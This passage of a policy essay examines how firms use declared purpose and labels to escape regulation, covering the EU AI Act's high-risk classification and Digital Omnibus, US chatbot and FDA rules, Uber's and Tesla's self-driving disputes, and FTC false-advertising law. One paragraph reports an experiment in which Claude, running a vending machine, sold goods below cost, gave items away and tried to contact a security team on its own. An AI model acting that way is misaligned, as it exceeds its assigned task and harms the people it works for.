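A vendor of recruitment software could use the first condition for a tool that only converts CVs to a standard format. The fourth is easier to abuse, since almost any recommendation "prepares" for the decision that follows it. To limit this, the Act always treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk. In EU data protection law, profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate somebody, including their performance at work. The clerk-scoring software does this, so its vendor cannot avoid the high-risk classification by describing the score as preparatory.

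Adding a human reviewer doesn't help the vendor much either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect high-risk classification under the Commission's draft guidelines, because a reviewer does not change a system's intended purpose or area of use. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status. An "approve all" button might take an employer outside a law on "solely" automated decisions, but it would not change the classification of this vendor's system.

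A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its assessment before it sells the system, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities on request. If an authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to get around the Act's requirements, the provider faces a fine.

Registration partly solves the problem that Wright and colleagues found in New York, where an employer that decided the law did not apply did not have to publish anything. Under the EU rule, a company that exempts itself must still register, which leaves a record. But this duty applies only to a provider that accepts that its system is on the Annex III list. A vendor that calls its product a general office assistant, with no listed purpose, registers nothing and leaves no record, so a company with something to hide would prefer that argument.

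### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late. Only one standard was out by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

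The European Commission had also wanted to abolish registration for systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3). The law firm Cooley reports that the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected this. They shortened the registration form instead. A provider no longer has to list the countries where it sells the system or summarise its grounds for treating the system as not high-risk. The entry will still name the condition the provider relies on for the exemption. A journalist or a rival could therefore learn that a provider claims its hiring tool performs a "preparatory task", but not why the provider thinks so. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but without the summary they will have less information for deciding which assessments to request.

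The delay also gives vendors a reason to sell early. The high-risk duties will cover a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Suppose the vendor sells its first copy of the clerk-scoring software in November 2027 and replaces the underlying language model the following spring. It would have a strong reason to call the new model a maintenance update. Developers of agents replace models often, so disputes over what counts as a significant change seem likely.

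For AI in regulated products, the Omnibus gave declared purpose more weight but limited its effect. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. AI used solely for convenience, automation or better performance, in ways unrelated to safety, is not a safety component. However, any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as one, whatever its maker calls it. If the failure of a lift's door controller would endanger passengers, for example, the maker cannot exclude the controller by describing it as a convenience feature. An engineer can test for that danger by making the controller fail.

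The Omnibus also added an annex that mentions "Agentic AI" without defining it. The term appears in a list of codes for the technologies that outside assessors are competent to examine, and the only Annex III systems on that list are biometric ones. Classifying a product as agentic under these codes does not affect whether it is high-risk.

### General-purpose agents and disclaimers

Annex III works best for products with one job. A general-purpose agent can both rank CVs and reconcile invoices, and its provider may never have mentioned either use. Even an agent with a narrow stated purpose may not keep to it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, offered to deliver products in person, and tried to contact the company's security team when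 told that it was a computer program. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

Gardhouse and colleagues read the AI Act as assuming that a system has clear limits at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. Agents make all three assumptions less reliable. Gardhouse and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a provider can avoid high-risk status simply by describing its agent's use as outside Annex III, or whether authorities may look at how customers use the agent.

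The European Commission proposed an answer in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act required this guidance by 2 February, but the draft came out on 19 May. It was still a draft at the end of July, when the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarised the state of the rules, and no final version appears to have followed. The draft's general principles do not mention agents, but their passage on general-purpose systems fits most agents.

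Under that passage, a provider is taken to intend high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude them, particularly if those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Ruling out hiring decisions in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote that use. Any limit must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

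A provider could challenge this strict reading because the guidelines are not binding and the Act refers to the use specified in the information the provider supplies. A company that has never mentioned hiring could say that it has specified no such use. The Commission could reply that a company advertising an agent "for any office task" has specified hiring too. That reply is stronger against a vendor that advertises broadly than against one that says little. Only the Court of Justice can settle which reading is correct.

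If the reading holds, it works much like the earlier model's rule requiring one description for everyone. A vendor that wants to sell its agent to recruitment departments cannot also disclaim recruitment. But a vendor whose customers mostly want help with invoices loses almost nothing by writing "not for hiring" on every page. Its agent can still rank applicants, and some customers will use it that way. The draft requires consistent descriptions, but its general principles do not require the vendor to block the use it has excluded.

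EU legislators have written a tougher test for another kind of AI. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if making such images is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design or capabilities make them a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and it lacks reasonable safeguards. A disclaimer does not protect a provider under the second test. If the same test applied to hiring, the vendor would have to either block the ranking of applicants or accept the high-risk duties.

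That would be harder to justify for hiring than for intimate images. Ranking applicants is lawful and often useful, and a filter would have trouble distinguishing it from summarising a stack of CVs. Nearly every capable language model can rank applicants, so nearly every general-purpose assistant would need a filter or a full compliance file. The test might still suit agents that come with a connection to recruitment software, since their makers have actively enabled that use.

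### When the customer changes the purpose

The Act deals with customers who ignore a disclaimer mainly through Article 25. A company that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the insurer buys a general office agent and sets it up to score clerks for dismissal, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must carry out the required testing, documentation and risk management.

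This closes the gap formally, because somebody always has the duties, but they may fall on a company that knows little about how the agent works. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that the model's developer has the technical expertise while the deployer knows the setting, and that agents widen this divide. The Omnibus addressed this by specifying that the original provider owes the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also added fines for providers that do not cooperate.

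But these duties do not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one. The same disclaimer that keeps the agent out of the high-risk category, if it is consistent enough, also frees the vendor from helping a customer who puts the agent there. This exemption has some merit, since a vendor that honestly warns customers against a use should not have to support it. But vendors that expect the use will write the same warning, and the insurer will have to document a system whose maker can refuse to answer its questions.

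The insurer may not notice that it has become a provider. Setting up a permanent scoring system is a fairly clear change of purpose, but a manager who asks an office agent which of five clerks to let go has arguably changed the agent's purpose too, without buying, building or reconfiguring anything. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, where it will have to specify how much a customer must do before taking on the provider's duties.

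Some rules apply whatever purpose a provider declares. The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such developers calls for testing the model with tools and in larger systems, as it would run in an agent. The risks every signatory must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These have little to do with harms such as a clerk losing a job because of a bad score.

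After setting out the classification problem, Gardhouse and colleagues concentrate on agents that are already high-risk and run on a model with systemic risk. They find that the Act fits even these agents poorly. For instance, it requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but allocating scarce housing assistance has no single correct answer against which to measure an agent's accuracy. These criticisms are separate from the classification problem, because better duties for high-risk systems would not apply to an agent whose provider had described it in a way that kept it out of that category.

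### The case for self-classification

Self-classification has practical advantages despite its loopholes. Many of the Act's duties concern how a provider designs, trains and tests a system, so the provider has to know about them before it has customers. If classification depended only on actual use, a vendor could learn two years after training a system that it should have checked the training data for bias. The provider also knows the product best, and an authority that had to approve every system in advance, including CV converters, would have little time for the dangerous ones.

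The burden on small companies matters too. Most EU companies are small or medium-sized, and the Omnibus justifies its shorter registration form as more proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. Under the draft guidelines, the provider makes the assessment and the authorities supervise the process. This division of work is common in European product law, and it is probably right for honest providers with simple products.

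This approach depends, however, on actual supervision. New York's experience with a complaint-driven agency is discouraging, and an EU authority has even less to go on when a provider says that its agent has no listed purpose. The profiling exception is a better safeguard than most because an inspector can check whether the software evaluates people, whatever the provider intended. Nannini and colleagues want providers to keep a list of an agent's actions and the people they affect, which would be a useful check on the declared purpose for the same reason. In their survey of common agents, one that screens CVs is high-risk, while a customer service agent becomes high-risk only if a company builds it into credit or insurance decisions.

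### Chatbots in Colorado and other states

Colorado's new law on automated decisions uses declared purpose to exclude products rather than to include them. According to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026), the law excludes a consumer-facing tool such as a chatbot if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision and an acceptable-use policy forbids that use.

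The first condition makes the exclusion harder to game than it would be if a disclaimer were enough. A developer that advertises its chatbot to landlords for screening tenants loses the exclusion even if its policy prohibits that use. The word "configured" extends the condition to how the chatbot is built, so a chatbot with a built-in tenant-scoring template fails even if no advertisement mentions the template. Writing the policy takes very little effort, and as Mayer Brown describes the law, the developer does not have to enforce it to keep the exclusion. It could learn that thousands of landlords were violating the policy and still claim the exclusion.

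Because the exclusion also applies to the tool, it could help someone who misuses the tool. Suppose the insurer's manager pastes a clerk's file into an ordinary chatbot, asks whether to dismiss the clerk, and follows the answer. The insurer might argue that the chatbot is not automated decision-making technology and that the clerk is therefore owed no explanation. The better answer is that the manager intended the tool for a consequential decision, or configured it for one by writing the prompt. EU law addresses this case more directly, since Article 25 gives new duties to whoever changes the tool's purpose.

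Other states have had to define chatbots for a different reason, to protect people who form attachments to them. In *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) sorted state and federal proposals and a few enacted laws, as of February 2026, by how they defined chatbots. For companion chatbots, they found definitions based on capability, behaviour and intent. These could give different results for a general-purpose assistant that its developer sells for office work but that a lonely user talks to every night.

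| Basis of the definition | Example | Is the assistant covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | California's SB 243 | Probably, because it can simulate a social relationship, however the developer markets it |
| Behaviour | New York's S-3008C | Only if it remembers past conversations, asks unprompted emotional questions and sustains dialogue on personal topics |
| Intent | The proposed federal GUARD Act | Probably not, if the developer neither designed nor marketed it for relationships |

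Under the intent-based definition, the developer can avoid the duties by keeping the word "companion" out of its advertising. To avoid New York's definition, it would have to change the product, for example by stopping the assistant from asking how the user is feeling, which would remove one of the features that encourage attachment. California's definition is harder to avoid but covers more products that nobody uses as companions. That may be why it excludes customer service bots, video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants, though each exclusion gives developers another label they can try to claim.

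Proposals on mental health chatbots differ in the same way. Bills in Alabama and Oklahoma would cover a system that somebody intentionally designed or modified to provide counselling, so a developer might try to avoid them by calling its product a "wellness coach". A Pennsylvania bill instead covers systems that hold therapist-like conversations and lead users to reasonably believe that they are getting mental health treatment. Changing the name would help a developer less under that bill, though a prominent warning might weaken the user's belief. Illinois's approach regulates any AI used to provide therapy that requires a licence, whatever the software is called.

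### Intended use in American drug and device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has dealt with declared purposes for much longer. A product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so a seller can try to avoid the FDA's requirements by claiming another purpose.

The FDA's regulations address this by defining intended use as the "objective intent" of the people responsible for a product's labelling. The agency can prove that intent from their statements, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances in which they distribute it. But the FDA clarified in 2021 that a company does not intend a new use of an approved product solely because it knows that doctors use the product that way.

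*United States v. Travia*, a criminal case from 2001, shows that circumstances can indicate a product's purpose even when the seller doesn't state one. The defendants had allegedly sold balloons of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, at a rock concert. They argued that the gas was not a drug under the statute because they had made no claims about it, on a label or elsewhere. A federal court in Washington refused to dismiss the charges, reasoning that buyers knew from the setting what the balloons were for, so the sellers had not needed to say it.

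An AI vendor's conduct can be as informative as its statements. Suppose a company's terms forbid using its agent for hiring decisions, and its advertisements never mention hiring. But the company rents a stand at recruitment fairs, connects the agent to software that stores job applications, and charges by the number of applicants. Under a rule like the FDA's, this conduct would be evidence that the company intends the agent for hiring. The EU's definition is narrower because it refers to information the provider supplies. The Commission's phrase "product positioning" might cover the fairs and the pricing, but it comes from a draft guideline, not the Act.

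The FDA's rule that knowledge alone does not establish intent would matter for agents too. A developer of a general-purpose agent will usually know that some customers use it to rank applicants, because those customers write in for help. Treating that knowledge alone as intent would make the developer responsible for every popular misuse and give it a reason to stop looking at how customers use its product.

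How the FDA regulates a low-risk product depends a good deal on the maker's claims. Under its general wellness policy, the agency does not apply device requirements to low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle and make no medical claims. In July 2025, it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wristbands, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP called it a wellness feature. The FDA answered that estimating blood pressure is inherently connected with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the company's description could not make it a wellness product.

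In January 2026 the FDA relaxed this position in its revised wellness guidance. Some non-invasive wearables can now report blood pressure as wellness products if, among other conditions, their makers do not offer them for diagnosing or treating disease. Two wristbands with the same sensor can therefore be in different categories because of what their makers claim. The FDA accepts this where it considers the risk low. A company could still exploit the rule, since a worried customer may interpret the reading the same way whatever the maker claims.

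In 2016 Congress decided that software that helps doctors make decisions is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must support or give recommendations to health professionals, and it must let them review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. Software for patients does not qualify. In January 2026 the FDA said it would not enforce device requirements against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

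A vendor can't meet the review condition just by stating that "the doctor decides", because an inspector can open the software and see whether it gives its reasons. The vendor could still meet it with three pages of reasoning that no doctor has time to read between patients. An agent that ordered the drug itself would presumably fall outside the exclusion, because it would do more than recommend one. Its vendor could bring it back within the exclusion by adding a button for the doctor to press, and whether that counted as a redesign would depend on how often doctors read the reasons before pressing it.

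## Self-driving cars: autonomous to buyers, driver assistance to regulators

California has spent a decade arguing with companies over what it means for a person to supervise a car's software. The state requires special permits for cars that can drive without anyone watching the road, but not for cars that need an attentive driver. Uber relied on this distinction in 2016 when it refused to get a permit. Tesla relies on it to keep its cars outside the permit system, although it has sold their software under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving".

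### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving features into six levels in a standard called J3016.

| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | The car, but a person must take over when it asks |
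| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | The car |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | The car |

The most important legal distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must keep watching the road and correct its mistakes. A Level 3 car lets the driver look away until it signals them to take over. The two cars could drive down the same road in exactly the same way.

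A feature with a higher automation level can handle fewer situations than one with a lower level. In 2023 California allowed Mercedes-Benz to sell a Level 3 feature that worked only on certain motorways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. Tesla's Level 2 software attempts junctions and city streets. The Mercedes feature ranks higher because Mercedes designed it to work without the driver watching the road.

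Under J3016, a feature's level depends on its manufacturer's design intent, so a road test can't determine it. A car that goes 1,000 miles without a mistake is still Level 2 if its maker designed it for a supervising driver. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also treat autonomy as a design choice in the levels they proposed for AI agents.

### What California's definition triggers

In 2012, California's legislature defined autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without a person physically controlling or monitoring it. The definition excluded cars with driver assistance, such as lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, that cannot drive without a person monitoring them. The current text, reproduced in Legalfina's *Section § 38750*, also requires the technology to meet SAE Level 3, 4 or 5.

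Two agencies use the definition. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling, explains that a manufacturer must first get approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run autonomous vehicles on public roads. If it wants to carry passengers, it then needs a carrier permit from the Commission. A company whose cars fall outside the definition avoids both the DMV's autonomous vehicle permits and the Commission's autonomous vehicle programmes.

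California now requires more of companies that make self-driving cars. Under rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test a car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy it commercially. It must also submit a structured argument that the car is safe, and report system failures, hard braking and miles travelled.

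### Uber in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016 Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, with a person in the driver's seat. The California DMV wrote to Uber the same day, ordering it to stop because it had no testing permit. Uber refused, arguing that the rules were meant for fully autonomous cars and that its own cars needed a person to monitor them, much like the driver assistance already on sale in Teslas (Reed, 2016, *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles*).

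Uber's reading of the text was plausible. The state's 2014 regulations, which Autoblog (2014) reprinted, defined an autonomous vehicle by its capability to drive without a person controlling or monitoring it, and Uber's cars did not yet have that capability. But almost no prototype does, which is why companies put test drivers in them. On Uber's reading, a company would need a permit to test a car only once the car no longer needed a test driver.

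The permit cost only $150, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*, so the fee can hardly explain Uber's refusal to get one. The reporting duties are a more likely reason. Permit holders had to report each time they switched off the autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine cases, and the state published the figures. The California DMV has since replaced those reports with narrower ones on system failures because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Uber may therefore have had a fair complaint about the reporting duties, but that did not make its cars driver-assistance systems.

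A week after the launch, the DMV moved to revoke the registrations of all 16 cars. It said it had issued them improperly because Uber had not marked the cars as test vehicles (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*). Uber stopped at once, sent the cars to Arizona, and obtained a California permit in March 2017. No court decided what "monitoring" meant, because the DMV could end the dispute by revoking the registrations.

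Uber asked California to treat its cars as ordinary driver assistance because a person was monitoring them. Later, in March 2018, one of its test cars hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the test driver had been looking at a phone instead of monitoring the car.

California's 2026 rules close the loophole that Uber tried to use. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the presence of someone who monitors the car and takes over when necessary "shall not affect" whether the car counts as an autonomous test vehicle.

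### Tesla's two descriptions

Tesla began using the name "Autopilot" in 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016. From May 2021, its marketing also described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

The company described the software differently to regulators. In November 2025 Tesla (2025) told the Public Utilities Commission that the system, by then called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", was Level 2 and that California law excluded such cars from its definition of autonomous vehicles. Planetizen's *Tesla Announced Human-Assisted Robotaxi Launch in San Francisco* reports that in July 2025 the Commission said Tesla could not carry the public in an autonomous vehicle, with or without a driver. The Level 2 classification therefore had immediate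 commercial value, because Tesla's ordinary charter permit let it carry passengers in a Level 2 car with a human driver.

Waymo, whose taxis have no driver, wanted the Commission to require the same quarterly reports from companies that carry passengers in Level 2 cars. Tesla objected that this would confuse two distinct technologies and produce "voluminous data of little value". Nine years after its own dispute, Uber asked for rules to stop companies from marketing Level 2 rides as autonomous. Tesla called the rules redundant because the DMV could already punish misleading advertising. The DMV was then pursuing such a case against Tesla, and three days later a judge proposed to rule against the company.

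Tesla kept both positions the following year. In February, Tesla (2026) again argued that Level 2 cars should stay outside the Commission's autonomous vehicle programmes. That month it also argued that it should be free to market its ride service with words such as "driverless" and "Robotaxi", according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). The Commission's proposed ruling in September did not address Level 2 cars.

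In Nevada, Tesla had a reason to claim more autonomy. In August 2026, the state's transportation authority approved its application to carry paying passengers in up to 5,000 "fully autonomous vehicles" during the first year of its permit, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Waymo's limit was 1,000. Tesla's statements in the two states may both be true, since it could run different software in Nevada or limit the cars to easier roads. To check, an inspector would have to compare the software versions and count how often people intervene in each fleet.

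### The false-advertising case

California's draft regulations in 2016 would have let companies advertise only Level 3, 4 or 5 cars as self-driving or capable of running on "auto-pilot", as Consumer Watchdog noted at the time. The rule that took effect in 2018 forbids manufacturers from describing a vehicle as autonomous unless it meets the legal definition. Center for Auto Safety (2018), a consumer group, cited this rule in a letter urging the DMV to act against "Autopilot". The group argued that the name made drivers less careful and put everyone else on the road at greater risk.

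The DMV first accused Tesla of false advertising in July 2022. While the case was pending, the legislature passed a law on how driver-assistance features are named and marketed. Since January 2023, a manufacturer or dealer may not name or market a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car is autonomous, and it must tell buyers what the feature can't do. This rule is harder to avoid than a list of forbidden words, which European fund managers got around by replacing "ESG" with "Select", because it applies to any misleading name.

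The DMV's case concerned advertisements that began before the new law. The accusations that went to a hearing were dated November 2023. An administrative judge refused to dismiss them in June 2024, heard the case in July 2025 and proposed a decision that November. The judge found that Tesla's naming of its features followed a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

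The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension began. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not suspend the licences.

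By then, Tesla had used one of the names for more than eleven years without losing a day of sales. It kept any profit the names brought in (M in the earlier model), and when the penalty finally came, Tesla could avoid it by changing its marketing. Another company might reasonably conclude that an exaggerated name is worth using until a regulator objects.

Tesla sued the DMV in a complaint dated 13 February, asking a Los Angeles court to vacate the order, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the request. In October 2026, a federal appeals court broke up a class action that buyers had brought against Tesla. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. Software vendors often change their sales pages, so customers of an agent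 sold as more autonomous than it is could also have trouble proving that they all saw the same claim.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla has consistently told drivers, in its manuals and on the car's screen, that they must pay attention. In 2016 it argued that Autopilot doesn't make a car autonomous, just as an autopilot doesn't make an aircraft autonomous. The comparison is accurate, but airline pilots train for years to supervise an autopilot, while most car buyers get no training.

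Tesla also complained that the DMV had taken too long to object. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that Tesla said the DMV had known both names from the start and that Tesla had relied on the agency's "implicit approval". The company also claimed a constitutional right to free speech. The complaint about delay has some merit, since a company that openly uses a name for years without objection may well assume that the name is lawful. But the DMV's silence did nothing to inform buyers. In its lawsuit, Tesla adds that the DMV never proved that the names had deceived consumers. A survey of what owners believed their cars could do would be better evidence on this than an argument about the word "autopilot".

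Drivers also bear responsibility. In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned two-thirds of the fault for a fatal crash to a driver who had reached down for a dropped phone while using Autopilot, and one-third to Tesla, which contested the verdict. Tesla says that drivers are seven times less likely to have an accident when its software is on, but a fair comparison would have to match the roads, the weather and the age of the cars. If even a small part of the benefit is real, heavy legal duties on Level 2 systems could lead to more deaths by discouraging companies from offering them.

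### Why both descriptions could survive

The DMV found that Tesla's cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, so Tesla seems to have classified them correctly to regulators. It misled buyers by over-labeling the cars. One could argue that the definition worked well.

A Level 2 car needs an attentive driver to be safe. A name that suggests the car can drive itself gives the driver a reason to stop watching, and so does software that goes for weeks without an obvious mistake. Tesla's marketing thus weakened the supervision that justified the lighter legal treatment. The legal definition ignored this effect because it depended on what the system could do without monitoring and, later, on SAE levels, which follow the manufacturer's design intent. Tesla could declare one intent to the state and suggest another to its customers, and the only remedy was a separate advertising case that took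 years. A rule tying marketing to regulatory status would have made Tesla either market the system as driver assistance or accept regulation as an autonomous vehicle.

The 2026 regulations give the DMV more freedom to look beyond a vehicle's declared level. They cover vehicles "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above, and the DMV can use any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle qualifies, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media. For example, it could cite a chief executive's promise that customers' cars will soon drive themselves.

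Tesla could reasonably respond that the promise was about a later version, and that both the statute and another sentence in the regulation still require a car that can drive without monitoring. A regulation cannot extend the statute it implements. The new wording will probably help more against a company openly testing a prototype, as Uber was, than against one selling a finished Level 2 product. The Teamsters union also sued in August to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

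### Federal crash reports

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes that happened while an automated driving system or a Level 2 driver-assistance system was in use, or within 30 seconds of its use. A carmaker therefore can't avoid the order by insisting that its product is only driver assistance. For Level 2 cars, the order covers crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or hit a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist. Tesla cited these reports to the Public Utilities Commission as a reason not to require new ones.

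The label still makes some difference, because companies must report more of the minor crashes if the car counts as autonomous. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 widened this gap slightly by removing the duty to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle had to be towed. It also gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes.

The reports give outsiders limited information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) says that Teslas had been standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged in two fatal crashes, and that Tesla redacted the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further cases in the same records. Without the miles driven, these counts don't give a crash rate. Tesla's cars also send it crash data automatically,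 so it may learn of crashes that a rival with less connected cars would miss, and a high count could partly reflect better detection.

NHTSA's power to order recalls doesn't depend on a car's automation level either. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after the agency concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention might not prevent misuse. Tesla added more alerts through a software update, a modest redesign that dealt with inattentive drivers more directly than a name change could.

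### How far software agents resemble cars

The clerk who approves payments in the insurer's claims software has much the same role as the driver of a Level 2 car. If the clerk stops reading the claims, the vendor can blame the clerk, as Tesla can blame the driver. A company testing an agent that is meant to run unattended could also use Uber's argument. It could assign an employee to monitor the agent and call it an assistant for as long as the employee is there.

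Supervision may be even weaker in a claims office than in a car. A driver who looks away risks being hurt, but a clerk who approves four hundred refusals without reading them does not. The clerk may also be responsible for dozens of agents working at once, rather than a single car.

Engineers could agree on a common scale of automation for cars because driving is a single task that they could describe in detail. An office agent might draft letters under close supervision but pay invoices on its own, so one level for the whole product would be misleading. A regulator would have to classify each task separately.

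Crash reporting would be harder to copy for AI agents. An airbag goes off whatever the manufacturer calls its software, and the police usually hear about a death, but someone whose claim an agent wrongly refuses may never learn that software was involved. A reporting rule for agents would need to be triggered by events that an outsider could verify, such as a payment reversed on appeal or a deleted database, and it would still miss wrongful refusals that nobody appealed.

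California could also stop Uber within a week because every car on a public road needs a registration, whereas an AI agent doesn't. An insurance regulator could threaten the insurer's licence, but a company that uses the same agent to collect unpaid bills or rank job applicants may have no licence.

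## Penalties for false claims: greenwashing and AI washing

California pursued Tesla under an advertising rule written for cars. No such rule covers the word "agent", so a vendor that exaggerates its software's autonomy is mostly subject to general laws against deceiving customers and investors. Regulators have long used those laws against greenwashing, which means making a product or company sound better for the environment than it is. Perkins Coie's *FTC Files New “AI Washing” Case* notes that the term "AI washing", for unfounded claims about AI products, comes from "greenwashing".

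### What a regulator has to prove

In the United States, the most important of these laws is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Since 1983 the FTC has treated a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that any particular customer believed the claim. It considers the overall impression an advertisement gives, so an ad with a misleading headline may be deceptive even if a footnote gives accurate information.

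A company must also have evidence for a factual claim before making it. Suppose the vendor of the insurer's software advertises that the software settles nine in ten insurance claims without human help. If the vendor has never measured this, the FTC can treat the advertisement as deceptive even if the figure later turns out to be right. Users' impressions are weak evidence. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the advertising industry's own review body has criticised AI companies for basing productivity claims on users' impressions rather than measurements.

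The same standards apply when the buyer is a business, even a sophisticated one, and vendors sell many agents to companies. In New York, job applicants could not find out how much an employer relied on its hiring tool, because only the employer had the records. The FTC's approach instead requires the company making a claim to have records that support it.

The FTC has less power to impose fines. Section 5 sets none for a first offence, so the usual result is an order to stop, sometimes with refunds. Each later violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088, according to the FTC. The agency can seek a fine for a first offence under its Penalty Offense Authority, but only if the company knew its conduct was unfair or deceptive and the FTC had already ruled against such conduct in a written decision.

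Separate laws protect investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can penalise an investment adviser for a misleading statement even if the adviser was only negligent. The main rule on fraud in the sale of shares requires at least recklessness, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted knowingly.

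### Rayon sold as bamboo

The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), known as the Green Guides, set out how the agency expects shoppers to understand words such as "recyclable". They are not binding, and the FTC still has to prove deception in each case. Sellers may call a product recyclable without qualification if at least 60% of buyers have access to a recycling programme that accepts it. They may call a product degradable without qualification only if the whole item breaks down within a year of normal disposal.

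The Guides have no such test for a broad word like "eco-friendly". They caution sellers against using one alone because, as the FTC explained in 2012, a seller is very unlikely to be able to "substantiate all reasonable interpretations". They advise naming the particular benefit instead. "Autonomous agent" is also open to different interpretations. One insurer might take it to mean that the software pays claims without approval, and another that nobody needs to check the payments afterwards. "Pays storm claims under $2,000 without approval" is much less ambiguous, and an inspector could compare it with the payment records.

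Guidance on particular words also goes out of date. The FTC began reviewing its Green Guides in December 2022, according to Mondaq's *Thoughts from FTC Commissioner Holyoak on the Green Guides*, but the version in force in July 2026 still dated from 2012. Guidance on the word "agent" would need revising much sooner.

In 2022 the FTC took action against the retailers Kohl's and Walmart. It alleged that since at least January 2015, each had sold at least two dozen textile products as bamboo and had advertised some of them as environmentally friendly. The fabric was rayon. Manufacturers can make rayon from bamboo, but doing so requires toxic chemicals and releases hazardous pollutants.

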